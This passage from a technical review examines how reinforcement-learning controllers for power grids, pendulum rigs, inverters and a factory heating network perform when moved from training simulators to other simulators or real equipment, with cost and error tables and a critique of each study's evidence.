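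One policy was "end-to-end", meaning it set every power level itself. He and colleagues compared it with model predictive control (MPC), a conventional method that uses a model to plan ahead, carries out the first step of the plan and then plans again. Their MPC controller planned one hour ahead and updated the plan every five minutes.

Other controllers combined the two approaches. Every half hour, a coordinator chose one of three modes for each resource, and a conventional optimiser then calculated the power levels. For solar power, the mode determined how heavily to rely on the forecast. The coordinator was either a policy trained by reinforcement learning or a language model, with or without training for the task. The table gives average operating costs, including penalties for missed targets, such as failing to charge cars.

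| Controller | Training simulator | Detailed network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end policy | 33,785 | 37,816 | 11.9% |
| Reinforcement-learning coordinator | 30,685 | 33,515 | 9.2% |
| Language model without task training | 34,025 | 36,876 | 8.4% |
| Language model with task training | 30,942 | 32,679 | 5.6% |

The 11.9% increase combines two effects. The detailed network may be more expensive to run under any controller, and the end-to-end policy may also depend on features of the simulator it trained on. The language model without task training can be used to estimate the first effect, because it never learned from the training simulator. Its cost rose by 8.4%, so dependence on the training simulator may account for only three or four percentage points of the end-to-end policy's increase. This estimate is rough because the language model worked through an optimiser and the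 end-to-end policy did not. MPC would have been a better reference, but the comparison between simulators omits it.

On the detailed network, the end-to-end policy cost 10.7% more than MPC, which cost 34,172. The difference was 7.0% in new scenarios of a familiar kind and 14.2% when forecasts were less reliable than in training. MPC was a reasonable baseline, because the best fixed combination of modes, which He and colleagues chose on separate validation scenarios, cost 34,278, about the same as MPC with its original settings.

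Both trained coordinators beat MPC on the detailed network. This suggests that learning can help when a conventional optimiser still chooses the actions, much as the learned correction did for the car powertrain described earlier. The reinforcement-learning coordinator was slightly cheaper than the trained language model in the training simulator, perhaps by chance, but cost 2.6% more on the detailed network, so an engineer who chose between them by training score would have picked the worse one.

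*Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance* (Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon, 2025) considers simulators that ignore battery losses and sensor errors. If a simulated battery returns all the energy it stores, buying power to use later saves money whenever the price rises. With a real efficiency of 65%, the later price has to be more than 1.5 times the earlier one, so a policy trained with the ideal battery could lose money on many of its trades.

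One method trains a classifier to recognise situations that are unlikely on the target system and changes the reward to discourage actions that lead to them. A second network removes random and systematic errors from the measurements. On a microgrid with solar power, a load and a battery, the method reduced energy costs by up to 2.6% at 80% efficiency, 17.5% at 65% and 10.2% at 50%. These maximum savings don't establish an advantage over a well-tuned conventional controller.

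The method uses information from the target system during training, so the test conditions were not entirely new to the policy. This information is easy to collect for daily battery scheduling but not for grid emergencies.

### Emergency load shedding

Tests of load shedding after a fault include fast dynamics, but they usually use the same simulator as training. The 39-bus controller from 2019, described at the beginning, was tested in 960 scenarios that combined four load levels from 80% to 120% of normal, 30 fault locations, four fault durations and two sets of motor parameters. Many of these conditions were not in the training set.

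The policy outscored conventional undervoltage relays in 92% of the 462 scenarios that required load shedding. Relays are an easy baseline to beat, because they were not designed to maximise the reward used for scoring. The policy's lead over MPC, the conventional optimiser in the earlier comparison, was much smaller when MPC had the correct motor parameters.

Vu and colleagues trained a similar controller on the same network with longer faults of 0.15 and 0.28 s. To enforce the safety limits, they added λf to the reward, where f is positive when all voltages are within the limits and negative otherwise. After each round of training, they doubled λ if any episode had broken the limits and halved it if none had. After five rounds with violations, λ was 32 times as large.

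They compared the resulting safe policy with one trained in the usual way. After a fault at bus 4, which both policies had trained on, the ordinary policy left three of the four monitored buses below the required voltage at some point in the recovery. The safe policy met the standard at all four. It also did better after a fault at bus 7, which neither policy had trained on.

One new fault location is a small test, especially because bus 7 was one of the three buses where the policy could already shed load. The motor parameters and equations stayed the same, and Vu and colleagues did not compare the policy with relays or MPC. The experiment supports adding a safety term during training, but gives little information about a grid whose loads behave differently.

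### Meta-learning for changing conditions

Meta-learning trains a policy that can adapt quickly once more is known about the grid it will control, whereas a policy that works for every possible grid condition may have to be cautious in all of them. In *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied meta-learning to load shedding on the IEEE 300-bus system, where the policy controls 46 buses and receives 200 measurements every 0.1 s.

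Besides the measurements, the policy receives a short list of numbers c, which acts like a set of adjustable dials. Let θ be the weights of the policy's neural network and J(c, θ) its expected return on a particular grid. Training aims to maximise

E[max over c of J(c, θ)]

where the average is over the training grids. In other words, the network should perform well on each grid once the dials have the best setting for it. Training and adaptation work as follows:

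1. Keep θ fixed and search for the best c for each of several grids.
2. Keep these settings fixed and adjust θ to raise the average return.
3. Repeat both steps until training ends.
4. When a forecast of the coming hour's conditions is available, build a simulator for those conditions and search only for c.

The last step is much faster than new training because c contains far fewer numbers than θ. On a cluster with 1,152 processor cores, it took 14.1 minutes, compared with 11.6 hours for the original training. If adaptation used all the cores, it took about 270 core-hours for each new forecast. Huang and colleagues propose training a day ahead and adapting within the hour before operation.

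Training covered four load and generation patterns, 18 faults and one set of motor parameters. In that set, motors made up 44% of the load at the affected buses and stalled at 0.45 per unit voltage after 0.032 s. The tests used four different sets, with motor shares from 35 to 55%, stalling voltages up to 0.53 per unit and stalling times up to 0.1 s. Four of the nine load patterns in the tests were also outside the training range.

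The adapted policy outscored a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in 94.7% of 1,440 test scenarios. In 88 of the scenarios, it restored the voltage to the required standard and the ordinary policy did not. After one 0.15 s fault, the ordinary policy left 11 buses below the standard and scored −25,833, while the adapted policy scored −2,715 and model predictive control (MPC) scored −2,742. MPC took 0.79 s per decision, too slow for a controller that has to act every 0.1 s, while the learned policy took 0.009 s.

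The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning gives the adapted policy a large advantage. Before each test, the search for c used a simulator with the same motor parameters as the test and loads within about three percentage points of the test values. The ordinary policy received no such update. The results show that adaptation works well with accurate information, but not how it performs when that information is wrong. Some of that information, such as the stalling voltage, is much harder to estimate than the next hour's load.

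Researchers have also applied meta-learning to slower grid tasks. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin, 2026) used it to restore supply to important customers after an outage, on test networks with 13 and 123 buses. The policy adapted to new outages in two to four episodes, while ordinary reinforcement learning took 15 to 20. It also reduced the average interruption time by 27 to 41% compared with the other methods, including MPC.

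The tests used outages and renewable generation patterns that were not in the policy's training, but they ran on the same power-flow simulator. MPC, the conventional controller, planned with a simplified linear version of the network equations, which was less accurate than the policy's simulator. The policy's lower interruption times may partly reflect that difference. The simulations also left out fast dynamics, so they can't show whether reconnecting a block of customers would cause a dangerous dip in frequency or voltage.

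### Attacks on power lines

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested policies that had won or placed highly in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. These policies adjust generator output and reroute power by changing the connections between lines. Another policy, the adversary, tries to cause a blackout by disconnecting a line every 50 steps. Each step represents five minutes, and a full run of 864 steps covers three days.

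On a network with 36 substations and 59 lines, one winning policy completed all 864 steps when there were no attacks. It lasted an average of 104 steps when attacks were chosen at random and seven when the trained adversary chose them. An adversary trained against another winner also worked against a policy not used in its training, reducing that policy's average survival from 451 steps to 98. Its attacks apparently targeted lines that were important to the grid itself, rather than exploiting a peculiarity of one policy.

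Pan and colleagues then trained a winning policy further while an adversary attacked it. They kept the adversary fixed rather than using the alternating method described in the previous section, because earlier work had found that method slow and no more robust. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout. Weighted attacks were more likely to hit lines that carried more power.

| Attacks in training | No attacks in test | Random attacks | Weighted attacks | Learned attacks |
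|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned adversary increased survival under learned attacks from less than four hours to about 28. It also helped under the other attacks and when there were no attacks. Training against random attacks showed no sign of protecting against learned ones, which fits the argument that averaging over random cases can miss the most harmful ones. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain the improvement from training against the learned adversary, because the policies trained on random and weighted attacks improved much less.

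The test attacks were within the range covered in training. The adversary could disconnect only about a sixth of the lines, and Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. They did not compare the policies with a conventional controller. Training and testing used the same simulator, so the tests measured robustness to outages rather than to errors in the grid model. As in the New England tests, the simulator calculated a new power-flow solution directly after each outage, without modeling oscillations or stalling motors.

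### When both simulators omit the same thing

Only the test by He and colleagues changed the network equations between training and testing, and neither of their simulators included fast dynamics. The load-shedding tests included fast dynamics but changed only the faults, loads and motor parameters. None of the tests added a protection function missing from training, or varied the inertia constant or communication delay. The dynamic tests all concerned voltage recovery, so they provide little evidence about frequency control.

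Even a test that changed all of these could miss an error that both simulators share. Let J_train and J_test be a policy's expected returns in the two simulators, and J_real its return on the real grid. The simulation-to-reality gap is then

J_train − J_real = (J_train − J_test) + (J_test − J_real)

A cross-model test measures only the first difference on the right. The second can be much larger.

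The load-shedding problem from earlier illustrates this. Suppose an engineer trains the 59.4 Hz trigger in a simulator with H = 5 s, where it scores 1.00, and tests it in another with H = 4 s, where it scores 0.80. The trigger keeps frequency above the limit in both, but neither simulator includes the 0.1 s that a real breaker takes to open. If the real grid also has H = 4 s, the load disconnects after 0.9 s and frequency falls below the limit. With a penalty of 10 points, the real score is −9.10. The gap between the training simulator and the real grid is therefore 10.10 points, but the test showed a drop of only 0.20.

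Adding detail to the second simulator helps only if the detail includes what the first simulator lacks, and the EMT models of the Odessa solar plants did not include it. Two models can share an error because they use the same plant data, or because the people who built them did not know about a protection function.

When engineers train a policy in one simulator and test it in a second, its failure is easier to interpret than its success, provided that the second simulator is more realistic and a good conventional controller can still cope there. Success is more convincing if the second simulator has reproduced a recorded disturbance. For example, engineers could train a policy on the standard 1996 model of the western North American grid and test it on the corrected model, which includes the controls and load behaviour that the standard model missed. The policy would then face modelling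 errors that contributed to a real blackout, although the corrected model could still be wrong about other events.

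## Tests on physical equipment

Running a policy on physical equipment can expose an error that every simulator shares, because the policy is acting on a real system instead of a model. Most such tests use laboratory rigs that are far simpler than a grid, but researchers can still measure the gap directly by running the same policy in the simulator and on the rig.

### The friction missing from a pendulum model

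Balancing a pendulum on a moving cart is a standard laboratory task in control. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two policies for it, each on a different model of the same rig. The detailed model included friction and the energy of the rotating parts. The simpler model left these out and used linear equations that hold only near the upright position. Every 0.01 s, each policy set the motor voltage from the cart's position, the pendulum's angle and their rates of change. It earned a point for each step in which the cart stayed within 0.2 m of the centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright.

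Both policies balanced the pendulum in their own simulators. Xu and Tran then recorded five runs of each on the real cart. The policy from the detailed model balanced the pendulum every time, and recovered when someone tapped the pendulum and tilted it by up to about 14 degrees. The policy from the linear model dropped the pendulum after 5 s in one run, and drove the cart off the track after about 4 s in another and almost 30 s in a third. In the other two runs it kept the pendulum up for more than 40 s, but the cart shook constantly.

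Neither simulator contained noise. Training without noise can therefore produce a policy that transfers to physical equipment, at least for this task, if the model is accurate. Random starting positions and random exploration during training probably helped, since both make it useful for the policy to respond to feedback.

A cross-model test gave only a faint warning of the failure. When Xu and Tran ran the linear-model policy in the detailed simulator, it balanced the pendulum there too, although the cart strayed slightly beyond 0.2 m. A much larger test, with about 81,000 starting states, was more revealing. The policy succeeded from 33% of them on the linear model but only 20% on the detailed one, where the other policy succeeded from 57%. (The starting states clustered around earlier successes, so only the differences between these percentages are meaningful.)

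To look for the cause, Xu and Tran used sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the motion changes when one parameter changes slightly. For a state variable z and a parameter p, the sensitivity is

s = p × ∂z/∂p

so if s = 2, a 1% change in p shifts z by about 0.02. They calculated this in the detailed model with each policy in control, and ranked twelve parameters by their overall influence. The cart's friction ranked fifth under the policy from the linear model and ninth under the other. The other two parameters that the linear model omitted ranked tenth or lower under both. Xu and Tran concluded that the missing cart friction was probably a main reason for the failure.

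With their parameter values, the motor's electrical braking resists the cart with about 7.7 newtons for each metre per second of speed, and friction adds another 5.4. The linear model includes the braking but omits the friction, so it lacks about two fifths of the real damping. A policy trained on this model therefore learns to control a cart that coasts further than the real one.

The ranking doesn't prove that friction was the cause, because the linear model differed in other ways too. Restoring only the friction and retraining would test this directly. Xu and Tran trained only one policy per model, so part of the difference could be due to chance in training.

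With no controller running, the omitted parameters had relatively little influence on the pendulum, so leaving them out looked reasonable. The friction became more important once a particular policy was in control. An engineer who simplifies a grid model should therefore repeat the sensitivity analysis with the trained policy running.

### A swing-up policy that broke the cart

The same researchers then trained a policy to swing the pendulum up from hanging, which requires large, fast movements. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* reports that the first version, trained without noise, succeeded in simulation but broke a plastic wheel on the real cart in about 2 s. At one point it had changed the motor voltage from −6.5 to 9.1 V in 0.02 s. When the researchers later reran the policy in simulation with moderate noise, it switched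 the voltage just as violently, so running this test first would have revealed the problem before the wheel broke.

Their remedy was to smooth the policy's commands with a low-pass filter. If c is the voltage that the policy requests and v is the voltage that the motor receives, then

v(t+1) = v(t) + (h/τ)(c(t) − v(t))

where h is the step length of 0.01 s and τ is a time constant of 0.3 s. Each step moves the voltage one thirtieth of the way to the requested value. Even a request to jump across the full 20 V range changes it by only 0.67 V per step, or 67 V per second, compared with more than 750 V per second before. The filter also ran during training, so the policy learned to work with the lag it causes.

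The researchers combined the filter with the narrow randomisation described earlier, which varied three motor parameters by up to 5%. They chose parameters with a low to moderate influence on the motion so that the simulator would stay close to the real rig. The resulting policy was the only one that worked on the real cart. It typically took 15 to 40 s to get the pendulum upright and stable, with the earlier balancing policy taking over near the top. Policies trained without randomisation failed, as did those trained with four parameters or all of them varying by up to 10%. One of these kept the pendulum swinging for 200 s without getting it close enough to upright.

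This is weak evidence that narrow randomisation is better, because the failed policies differed in both the number of parameters and the width of the ranges. The simulated scores are more informative. In a nearly noise-free test, the successful policy scored −1,371, slightly worse than the −1,334 and −1,341 of two policies trained without randomisation, so an engineer choosing by this score would have picked a policy that failed on the cart. Under severe noise, the successful policy got the pendulum near upright in all 100 runs, while no other policy did so in more than 88.

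### A learned correction on a powertrain bench

The car-powertrain controller described earlier adds a limited learned correction to a conventional controller. In November 2026, Yonezawa and colleagues reported tests on a bench with three moving masses, a linear motor and an adjustable gap that imitates the play between gear teeth. They ran the policies without changing them after training, with a new decision every 6 ms. The table gives the tracking error for two gap widths, each with a different pattern of driving force. The values for the learned controllers are averages over five trained policies.

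| Controller | 5 mm gap | 7.5 mm gap |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.739 | 1.119 |
| Randomised policy alone | 0.400 | 0.546 |
| Conventional controller | 0.263 | 0.369 |
| Conventional controller plus learned correction | 0.234 | 0.361 |

The correction reduced the conventional controller's error by 11% with the smaller gap and 2% with the larger one. The 2% improvement could be within the variation between runs, which isn't reported for the conventional controller. The randomised policy alone had about 1.5 times the conventional controller's error, much as it did in simulation under ordinary conditions.

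In the recordings, the learned correction opposed the conventional command when the gap opened, which slowed the motor and softened the impact as the parts met again. The policy trained alone settled at the wrong position. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect the cause was friction that their simulator lacked. The conventional controller compensates for such friction by adding up the remaining error over time and pushing harder until the error disappears.

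Both gap widths were within the training range, so the bench tests included few deliberate departures from the training conditions. The friction and ageing of the bench's dampers were less controlled, but they were more like the errors an engineer would meet in practice.

### Compressing an inverter controller

In *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to hold the output voltage of a three-phase inverter steady when its load changes. The controller has to act every 100 microseconds (µs). The trained network has 13,442 parameters and would need about 33 µs per decision on a typical control chip, a third of the time available.

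Yang and colleagues shortened the computation time by policy distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the actions of a larger one. Most of the training data come from steady operation, so a copy trained with equal weight on all the data would be accurate there but poor during load changes. They therefore gave ten times as much weight to moments when the voltage error was changing quickly. The smaller of their two copies has 487 parameters and takes an estimated 1.1 µs to compute an action.

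Both copies were tested on a kilowatt-scale inverter. The table gives the results when the load's resistance dropped suddenly from 200 to 50 ohms. A PI controller responds to the present error and to the error accumulated over time. Distortion measures how far a waveform departs from a smooth sine wave.

| Controller | Voltage distortion | Current distortion | Steady-state error |
|---|---|---|---|
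| PI controller | 0.77% | 5.41% | 0.19% |
| Model predictive control | 0.83% | 4.04% | 0.54% |
| Copy with 2,687 parameters | 0.56% | 3.26% | 0.39% |
| Copy with 487 parameters | 0.57% | 3.38% | 0.44% |

The learned controllers had the least distortion, but about twice the steady-state error of the PI controller. Some of that error may come from the equipment, because the PI controller's error also rose on the hardware, even though it was not trained in a simulator. If the percentages refer to the peak phase voltage of about 310 V, the PI controller's error rose from 0.01 V in simulation to about 0.6 V on the hardware, and the larger copy's error rose from 0.06 V to about 1.2 V.

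Two of the learned controllers' main advantages in simulation remain untested on hardware. After the same load change, the simulated voltage overshot by less than 1% with the learned controllers and by 2.1% with the PI controller, but the hardware results include no figures for overshoot. Yang and colleagues tested wrong component values only in simulation, with the filter's inductance 20% too high and its capacitance 20% too low.

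Distillation solves a computing problem but does not narrow the simulation-to-reality gap. The smaller network learns from the larger network's behaviour in the simulator, so it inherits any dependence on the simulator's errors.

### Learning two gains instead of a whole controller

Das, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Inverter Control*, kept an inverter's existing PI current controller and used learning only to choose its settings. Apart from some fixed terms, the controller calculates

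u = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt

where e is the difference between the desired and measured current. Training represented this formula as a very small neural network whose only adjustable weights were the two gains. It raised K_p from 1 to 1.44 and K_i from 5 to 12.79.

In the hardware test, one inverter established a small grid and a second one joined it after 15 s, using the learned gains. The second inverter's output spiked slightly and settled immediately. Das and colleagues observed that the hardware performed better than the simulation. They didn't show a hardware run with the old gains, so the test shows that the learned gains worked but not that they were better than the old ones.

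In another version, a neural network adjusted the two gains continuously. This version settled faster in simulation, but the inverter's microcontroller could not run the network the required 24,000 times per second. The kind of compression that Yang and colleagues used might solve this problem.

Das and colleagues argue strongly against replacing the whole controller. A network that sets the voltage directly may behave unpredictably in situations its training didn't cover. Many high-power inverters have also passed long testing and certification, so replacing their control software would be impractical. Changing two gains in the existing controller is much less intrusive.

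Learning so little lets an engineer check every controller that training could choose. In the earlier example, a deviation follows x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) and the rule is u = −kx. If training may choose any k, it picks 1.1, and the deviation grows when each action takes effect one step late. If the engineer allows only values between 0.2 and 0.9, every possible k makes the deviation die out, with or without that delay, so even a badly misleading simulator can't lead training to an unstable choice. But this range is too wide for a delay of two steps, when any k above about 0.59 makes the deviation grow.

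A limit on the size of a learned correction works in a similar way. With k = 0.6 and no delay, the deviation follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + v(t), where v is the correction. If v never exceeds 0.05 in either direction, it can add at most 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1 to the deviation in the long run, whatever the network has learned. In Yonezawa and colleagues' bound for the powertrain, the learned part's contribution is also proportional to its maximum size. A tighter limit also reduces how much the network can improve control. On a grid, even a small correction could matter if it disconnects load when the frequency is close to a limit.

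### A heating network in a research factory

A deployment at the Technical University of Darmstadt gave a learned controller more authority over a larger system. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses its use in the heating network of a research factory. The network has a gas boiler, two units that produce both heat and electricity, and a heat store. The policy controlled these four components directly rather than advising an operator, choosing one of three settings for each every three minutes. Existing local controls handled the pumps and valves. If the temperature of a buffer tank left its permitted range, the factory's usual rule-based controller took over until the temperature returned to that range.

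The simulator was a detailed physical model that engineers had fitted to measurements from the factory. In a two-day check, its total for electricity was within 6% of the measured total, and its total for gas was within 5%. The table compares the learned policy with the rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three real days.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
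|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Carbon dioxide (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned policy cut costs by 18% and kept temperatures slightly closer to the target. On the real network, its carbon dioxide emissions were still lower, but it cost about 4% more than the rules and fell short of the target temperature by more than three times as much.

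Total rewards over such different periods are easier to compare per day. The learned policy's reward fell from about −15 per day in simulation to −99 on the real network, while the rules' reward fell from −20 to −32. The rules were not trained on the simulator, so their drop of about 11 points roughly indicates how much harder the real conditions were. Harder conditions therefore leave more than 70 points per day of the learned policy's drop unexplained. This estimate is uncertain because each real test lasted only three days and the starting temperatures differed.

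Some of the policy's weaknesses appeared in simulation as well as in the factory, so the gap did not cause them. The policy switched the heat store frequently between charging and discharging, left one of the two heat-and-power units idle, and made little use of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the training design, which gave the policy no forecasts and undervalued later rewards. The much larger temperature shortfall appeared only on the real network.

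The deployed policy performed worse than the rules, but it did not endanger the system, because a fallback controller was available and temperatures changed slowly enough for it to take over. In a grid emergency, a fallback may not have time to help.

### Fitting the simulator to measurements

Engineers often respond to a gap by adjusting the simulator's parameters until it reproduces recorded behaviour. If s(t) is the recorded state, a(t) the action and h_p the simulator with parameters p, they choose the p that minimises

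Σ ‖s(t+1) − h_p(s(t), a(t))‖²

For the heating network, several fitted parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges. This usually means that their values are compensating for a problem elsewhere, and Lademann and colleagues suspect remaining model errors or faulty measurements. The fitted totals can then look accurate even though the individual equations are wrong.

Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, trained a neural network to predict how a hydraulic cylinder responds to its valve. A network trained to predict one step ahead was inaccurate over longer periods because its errors built up, so they trained theirs on chains of 70 predictions, each starting from the one before. Its error in predicting the hydraulic force was 0.0006 in normalised units, compared with 0.57 for the physics-based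 equations.

A model fitted to recordings describes only the kind of operation they contain. Maitan and colleagues collected theirs while a stable controller followed random force targets. A model fitted to recordings of a grid in normal operation has the same limitation.

### Further training on the equipment

The hydraulic experiment also tested whether a policy improves with training on the real machine. The policy adjusted the two gains of a conventional force controller within fixed limits. It trained first in the fitted simulator and then on the machine. The 160 episodes of 1,800 steps amount to 48 minutes at 100 decisions per second.

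Training on a powerful machine is risky, so Maitan and colleagues added a safety filter that estimates whether the force error is shrinking fast enough. If it isn't, the filter makes the smallest change to the valve command that should correct this. In a separate test with randomly changing gains, many of them negative, the cylinder was unstable without the filter. The filter stabilized it with corrections that averaged only 0.3% of the maximum command. The filter failed when the gains exceeded 100, so the researchers restricted the policy to lower gains.

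The table gives the average force error in newtons when the target force rose and fell by 300 newtons at four different frequencies.

| Controller | 0.5 Hz | 1 Hz | 1.5 Hz | 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gains | 3.27 | 6.31 | 9.73 | 12.97 |
| Policy trained only in simulation | 5.32 | 6.76 | 10.18 | 12.97 |
| Policy trained further on the machine | 5.51 | 5.95 | 8.71 | 11.35 |

Training on the machine reduced the error by 12 to 14% at the three higher frequencies and increased it by about 4% at the lowest. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself, since the simulation-only policy didn't get an equally long second round in the simulator.

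The policy trained only in simulation did no better than the fixed gains at any frequency, even though the simulator's prediction errors were very small. At 0.5 Hz, both learned policies did much worse than the fixed gains. Both could have chosen those same gains, so the shortfall reflects how well they learned, not the range of gains available to them.

Further training on grid equipment suits routine tasks such as small voltage adjustments, where a poor action does little harm and shows up in the next measurement. It doesn't suit emergency load shedding, for the same reasons that the original training isn't done on the live grid.

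### Adaptive control around a fixed policy

Adaptive control leaves the policy unchanged and tries to make the real system behave like the simulator. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, write the real dynamics as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + σ

where f and g come from the simulator and σ contains everything that the simulator gets wrong. While the policy runs, the adaptive controller does the following at each sampling step:

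1. Predict the next state with the simulator's equations and the current estimate of σ.
2. Compare the prediction with the measurement, and update the estimate.
3. Smooth the estimate with a low-pass filter.
4. Add an action to the policy's command that cancels the estimated error.

The load-shedding problem shows how this could work if the grid also had a battery that the controller could adjust freely. With H = 4 s instead of the simulator's 5 s, a loss of 0.1 per unit makes frequency fall at 0.75 Hz per second instead of 0.6. The adaptive controller detects the difference and raises the battery's output to 0.02 per unit. The remaining shortage of 0.08 per unit makes the real frequency fall at 60 × 0.08 / (2 × 4) = 0.6 Hz per second, as in the simulator. Even the timer would then shed load at nearly the right moment, though frequency would still dip slightly below the limit because the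 correction takes a moment to build up.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate shrinks as the controller samples faster, though measurement noise and computing time limit how fast it can sample. They tested the method in simulations and on real hardware. The method assumes that the unknown effects change at a limited rate, which excludes the sudden loss of a power plant. It can cancel only errors that act through the same channel as the control, so a battery's active power can offset a missing governor response but not the reactive power that a stalled motor draws. Breakers that disconnect whole blocks of customers can't make the small continuous adjustments that the method needs.

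### Tests that keep part of the grid in simulation

All of this equipment stood in laboratories or a research factory. According to Lademann and colleagues, very few studies of learned control in industrial energy systems go beyond simulation to real equipment. For a large grid, engineers can use an intermediate step called hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which they connect the physical controller to a computer that simulates the grid in real time. The computer sends the controller voltage and current signals like those it would measure in the field, and the controller's commands change the simulated grid. In a more elaborate version, an amplifier reproduces the simulated voltage at full power, so a real inverter can be part of the test.

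The term also has a looser use. The swing-up study applies it to a real pendulum controlled by a computer program, with none of the physics simulated, whereas grid tests usually combine a real controller with simulated physics.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal slow computation, communication delays, rounding errors and wrongly connected signals, but not physics that the simulated grid lacks. For example, a load-shedding controller with the 59.46 Hz threshold from earlier would pass a test with a real breaker that takes 0.1 s to open and a simulated grid with H = 5 s, but would still breach the limit on a real grid with H = 4 s. The simulated grid also has to run in real time, which can force engineers to leave out detail that a slower simulation would include.

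A utility can also let a learned controller give advice before letting it act. The controller receives live measurements and proposes, for example, a new voltage set-point every few minutes, and an operator decides whether to use it. This tests the controller on real measurements, but if the operator rejects a proposal, nobody observes its effect. Only a simulator can estimate that effect, and the estimate is subject to the simulator's errors. A success rate based on accepted proposals also leaves out those the operator considered dangerous. A report of such a trial therefore needs to state how many proposals the operators carried out and whether the utility or the developer judged the results.

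Emergency load shedding happens too fast for an operator to review each action. A utility could run the policy alongside the existing relays, without giving it control, and record what it would have done. Severe faults are rare, so such a trial might run for years before one occurred, and the utility would still have to simulate the effect of the policy's choice.
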